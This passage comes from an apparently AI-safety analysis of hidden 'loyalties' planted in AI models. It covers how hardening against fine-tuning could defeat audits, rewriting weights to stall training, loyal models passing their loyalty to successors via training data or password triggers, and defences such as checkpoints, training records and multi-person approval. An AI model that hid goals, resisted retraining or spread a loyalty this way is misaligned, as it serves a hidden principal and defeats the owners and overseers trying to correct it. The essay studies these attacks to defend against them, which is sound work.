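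They tested the idea on 65 models, attacking each with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. Sixty-four were versions they had saved at different stages of the eight kinds of unlearning, and the other was a TAR model that its developers had released. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models. Some of the researchers worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute and ran one of its prompt attacks, which the rest of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

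Fine-tuning also needed much less computation. The longest fine-tuning attack took 50 steps, while the two methods that used gradients to search for prompts took 2,560 to 25,600 passes through the model.

When short fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles brought back more of a model's hazardous knowledge, prompt attacks also tended to recover more. This held less strongly for the institute's private attack. An auditor who doesn't know which attacks a model will face can therefore learn something about how vulnerable it may be by fine-tuning it on harmless text.

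Casper (2025) says in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* that if a model has a harmful capability, even one behind an unknown trigger, fine-tuning brings it out at least as well as any other method. If this holds for planted loyalties, an auditor could show that the behaviour was there without finding the trigger. This would not remove the loyalty, and the auditor would still have to decide what behaviour to train towards.

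It matters a great deal which behaviour an auditor trains the model towards. Che and colleagues ran tampering attacks using two tests of biological ability, and the results on the first predicted little about the results on the second. They conclude that tampering can reveal how a model will respond to new attacks, but not necessarily how it will do on new tasks. An auditor who trains towards favouritism for one politician may likewise learn very little about favouritism for another.

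Auditors would lose much of this evidence if hardening worked. Take an invented example in which 5 percent of models from some source have a planted loyalty, and an audit by fine-tuning exposes 80 percent of the loyalties without any false alarms. If a model passes the audit, the chance that it has a loyalty falls to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1 percent

Now suppose hardening cuts the audit's success rate to 10 percent. The chance after a clean result is then

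(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 4.5 percent

so the audit has told the auditor almost nothing.

An auditor who saw only the small gains from fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' tests of TAR might have concluded that it had removed the hazardous knowledge. But Qi and colleagues recovered most of that knowledge from TAR models by raising the learning rate more gradually. The two teams didn't test exactly the same models, but the comparison suggests that a defence can mislead an auditor and still fail against a patient attacker.

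Casper argues that resistance to tampering should be a central goal for both open and closed models. He thinks a model's resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. But this resistance is good evidence of safety only if the model has no hidden behaviours, because someone who hardened a hidden loyalty would also be training the model to resist fine-tuning.

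A trustworthy developer could avoid the problem by auditing the model before hardening it. An outside auditor could also ask for the unhardened version. But if the supplier planted the loyalty, the supplier chooses which version to hand over, so the auditor would need independent proof that it was the unhardened one.

### Resistance as a warning sign

Perhaps an owner could treat unusual resistance to training as a reason for suspicion. If a model from one supplier needs ten times as much training as similar models to learn the same behaviour, somebody may have interfered with its weights. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* mentions two ways an attacker with access to the weights might do this. One is to train the model against simulated tampering, as TAR does. The other is to rewrite the weight matrices so that some of their singular values become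 very large, which stalls fine-tuning. An owner could look for unusually large singular values without training the model.

An owner would notice general resistance to training fairly easily, because it would affect her own work. A careful attacker would therefore want the model to resist only training against the loyalty. An owner who didn't know about the loyalty would see nothing strange, since the model would learn contract law or customer service at the normal speed. The P-Trojan backdoor was even better disguised, because ordinary training tended to strengthen it.

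The sign is therefore most useful to an owner with a list of suspects. She could train the model to be impartial about each one in turn and compare the learning curves. If the model learns quickly for 499 names and very slowly for one, the hardening has given her a strong lead on the loyalty, even if the training never succeeds.

There are also innocent explanations for such resistance. The model may have seen a lot of text about that person, or the developer may have hardened a legitimate refusal to defame politicians. Such explanations will become more common if hardening does. Developers could make innocent cases easier to recognise by publishing which behaviours they have hardened and roughly how much training each should withstand. An owner who found strong resistance in an unlisted behaviour would then have reason to investigate.

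### Removers with an earlier copy

The developer can remove a hardened behaviour much more simply by going back to a checkpoint from before the hardening. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a safeguarded model is often a modified version of one that lacks safeguards. But their attacker receives only the safeguarded weights, so their tests don't cover anyone who still has the original. Hardening doesn't affect such a person, who never has to train the hardened model.

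This limits what a hardened refusal to help seize power could achieve. If a company trains its model to refuse such help and then hardens the refusal, its leaders can still order staff to load a checkpoint from before the hardening and train a version without the refusal. So the hardening doesn't protect against an attempt to seize power by the people who control the developer.

It might still delay others, depending on what they can get hold of.

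| Who wants the model's help | What they can probably reach | Effect of a hardened refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's leaders | Earlier checkpoints, training code and large amounts of computing power | None |
| A rogue insider | Often just the finished model and a modest amount of computing power | Some delay, unless the insider can also open the checkpoint store |
| A thief | Whatever files the thief managed to steal | Some delay if those are only the final weights |
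| A later owner, for instance after a takeover | Whatever the previous owner kept | Some delay if the earlier checkpoints are gone |

Whether the refusal holds then depends largely on who can access the old checkpoints. Requiring several people to approve access might protect it better than a stronger hardening method would. It would also make the hardening more useful, since a lone insider would have to attack the hardened model.

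The company could delete the unhardened checkpoints, but it would lose its best means of removing a loyalty somebody planted late in training. It can't know in advance whether it will need them. Keeping them under shared control seems better, although leaders acting together could still access them.

If the developer filters dangerous biology out of the pretraining data from the start, going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't help a misuser, because the earlier checkpoints weren't trained on it either. The misuser would have to teach the model the subject or train a new one on unfiltered data. Refusals lack this protection, since earlier checkpoints are likely to be more compliant.

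Old checkpoints can help the owner remove a planted loyalty, but only if somebody has discovered it. If she has a reliable test for the loyalty, she can find out when it appeared by binary search. She tests the checkpoint halfway through training, then the one halfway through whichever half must contain the change, and so on. This takes about log₂K tests for K checkpoints, or about seven for a hundred. She can then restart from the last clean checkpoint and leave out the data that planted the loyalty.

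The search can go wrong if the loyalty doesn't appear as soon as someone plants it. Gloaguen and colleagues planted behaviours that stayed dormant until later fine-tuning activated them. A checkpoint with a dormant loyalty would pass the test and seem safe to restart from.

A customer who bought only the finished model usually has no earlier checkpoints, but she may be able to find the model it was built from, since many models are modified versions of ones that anyone can download. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from the weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. If the supplier's model descends from a public one, the customer can adapt the public model herself. This helps only if the loyalty was added after the public release.

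Nobody has a reason to do any of this if the loyalty is undiscovered. Suppose, using invented figures, that redoing the last part of the training would cost $20 million and that a loyalty would do $1 billion of damage. On a simple calculation, the owner should redo the training if she thinks a loyalty is more than 2 percent likely. If she puts the chance at one in a thousand, it would justify spending only $1 million. An attacker might therefore gain more by keeping the loyalty hidden than by hardening it.

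Even after a hidden loyalty is discovered, someone has to be willing to remove it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* observes that a secretly loyal model has an ally in its principal, who may have money and authority. A principal who runs the company could call the evidence inconclusive, refuse to pay for retraining, or have the old checkpoints deleted.

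### The cost of starting again

The cost of training a new model puts a ceiling on how much protection hardening can give. Nobody will spend more on removing a behaviour than it would cost to get an equally good model without it. If R is the most that hardening can make someone spend, then

R ≤ min(C_earlier, C_scratch, C_other)

where C_earlier is the cost of going back to an old checkpoint and repeating the training since then, C_scratch is the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, and C_other is the cost of switching to a model that somebody else has already made. For people without access to old checkpoints, the first cost doesn't apply.

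Current safeguards are far below this ceiling. According to Casper and colleagues, even a safeguard that withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome. They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can at best make the work onerous. The ceiling may also be lower for a misuser than the formula suggests, because he might need only one of the model's abilities and could train a smaller model that has it.

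The ceiling also falls over time as computers and training methods improve. Suppose a model costs $10 million to train today and the cost falls by a factor of 4 each year. After four years, training an equivalent model would cost about $39,000. If the cost fell by a factor of only 1.4 each year, it would still be about $2.6 million. So even a perfect safeguard on a published model would give the world only a limited time to prepare, and how much time depends on how fast training costs fall, which is hard to predict.

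For an owner worried about a loyalty, C_other may be the figure that matters. A ministry that distrusts its model can buy one from another supplier, often for much less than training its own would cost. Switching also doesn't require the ministry to know whether the loyalty exists or how well somebody hardened it, but the replacement might not have been examined either.

### Loyal models that train their successors

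Companies regularly replace their models, so a loyalty that survives all fine-tuning would still disappear when the company retired the model. An attacker who wanted lasting influence would have to plant the loyalty again in each new model, risking exposure every time, or rely on the loyal model to pass it on to its successors.

In Forethought's scenario of automated AI research, the loyal model might write some of the next model's training data, grade its answers or review the code that trains it. If this continued long enough, every advanced system from the company would serve the same hidden principal. Davidson thinks these attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

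He also describes two versions that depend on a password. In one, an insider slips the password into a company's code or the instructions it gives its models. Copies that receive it become loyal and pass it on to the copies they work with. In the other, the password only switches off a model's safeguards, and the insider then uses that model to help plant a loyalty in later ones. Davidson considers this less worrying than the other attacks but possibly much harder to defend against.

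A developer who can retrain from scratch is best placed to remove a hidden loyalty, because a new model with random starting weights has none. But if the old model prepared the data and judged the results, the new one might acquire the loyalty during training. To start again safely, the developer would have to check or replace everything the suspect model had worked on.

A loyalty might not last for many generations. If each new model acquires it with probability q, the chance that it survives n generations is qⁿ. A loyalty has a 59 percent chance of lasting five generations if q is 90 percent, and about a 3 percent chance if q is 50 percent. It might also change slightly each time until it no longer served the original principal. But a capable model could check whether each attempt had worked and try again, which would make q much higher than it would be without those checks.

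Researchers have shown that one model can pass simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, to another through training data that never mention them. It isn't clear that anything as complicated as a general loyalty could spread this way. A model that deliberately tampered with its successor's training would not have to rely on this effect.

Developers could use a different company's models to check the work. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that loyalties should be uncorrelated across companies, so a model from one company can help verify a model from another. This is less reassuring if the attacker is a state, which might have planted the same loyalty in several companies' models.

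### Measures that would still work

Most proposals for dealing with planted loyalties try to prevent or detect them. Davidson groups the measures into three plans. Under Plan A, a company makes sure nobody can swap a widely used model for another, audits its models for hidden goals and keeps tamper-proof records of all its training data. Plan B leaves out the records, and Plan C includes only the audits. Davidson suspects leading AI companies are currently at Plan C.

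| Measure | Would it work against a hardened loyalty? |
|---|---|
| Tamper-proof records of training data | Yes. Hardening doesn't change the records, and the extra examples it needs would appear in them. |
| Approval of changes by several people | Yes, if it stops the loyalty from being planted. It does nothing afterwards. |
| Checks that the model in use is the approved one | Yes, against a swap. They don't help if the approved model is already loyal. |
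| Audits by conversation | About as well as before. They already miss many narrow loyalties. |
| Audits by fine-tuning | Less well, since hardening could stop the behaviour from appearing. |
| Cleaning by further training | Less well, especially if the owner doesn't know the target. |
| Clean checkpoints | Yes, but only after someone has found the loyalty or has strong reason to suspect it. |

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes an exercise in which records of training data helped auditors identify a model's hidden goal, after they found the data that had planted it. An attacker could try to disguise such data, perhaps by using his own computers to work out which innocent-looking examples have the desired effect. He would still have to get those examples into the records, where investigators could re-examine them as detection methods improve.

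Requiring several people to approve each training run should be particularly effective against hardening. An outsider can sometimes plant a simple backdoor by getting poisoned text into the training data, but hardening it with simulated attacks in the style of TAR or PATCHER also requires control of the weights or the training code, and considerable computing time. The attacker would therefore have to get a large and unusual job past the approvers. The requirement has to cover executives too, since they are among the people a hidden loyalty is most likely to serve.

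The attacker may leave traces before training begins. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, he would most likely direct an automated AI researcher to do the work. His instructions would then be in the logs of conversations between staff and AI systems, which a company can keep and search. A request to make a loyalty survive fine-tuning would be hard to explain, except perhaps for someone with a plausible research project on that subject.

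Records and checkpoints are more useful together. If a company has kept both, an investigator can take one checkpoint, repeat the recorded training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two will usually differ slightly, because large computations are rarely exactly repeatable, but a large difference would suggest that somebody left training out of the records. Hardening offers no protection against this check, which doesn't depend on the model's outputs or how well it resists change. Repeating a whole training run would be very expensive, but an investigator could repeat a few randomly chosen stretches.

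Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods with a similar purpose, which let a developer prove that a model went through a particular training process without revealing the private details. These methods could suit suppliers who won't show customers their data, but the proof is reassuring only if somebody trustworthy has examined the process and the data.

The supplier has to start keeping such records before training begins, because a customer can't reconstruct them from the finished weights. The ministry in the opening example could therefore require them before buying the model. Without them, it would have to rely on conversation tests, which Lamerton and Roger's models mostly passed, and on its own fine-tuning, which a hardened loyalty would be designed to survive.
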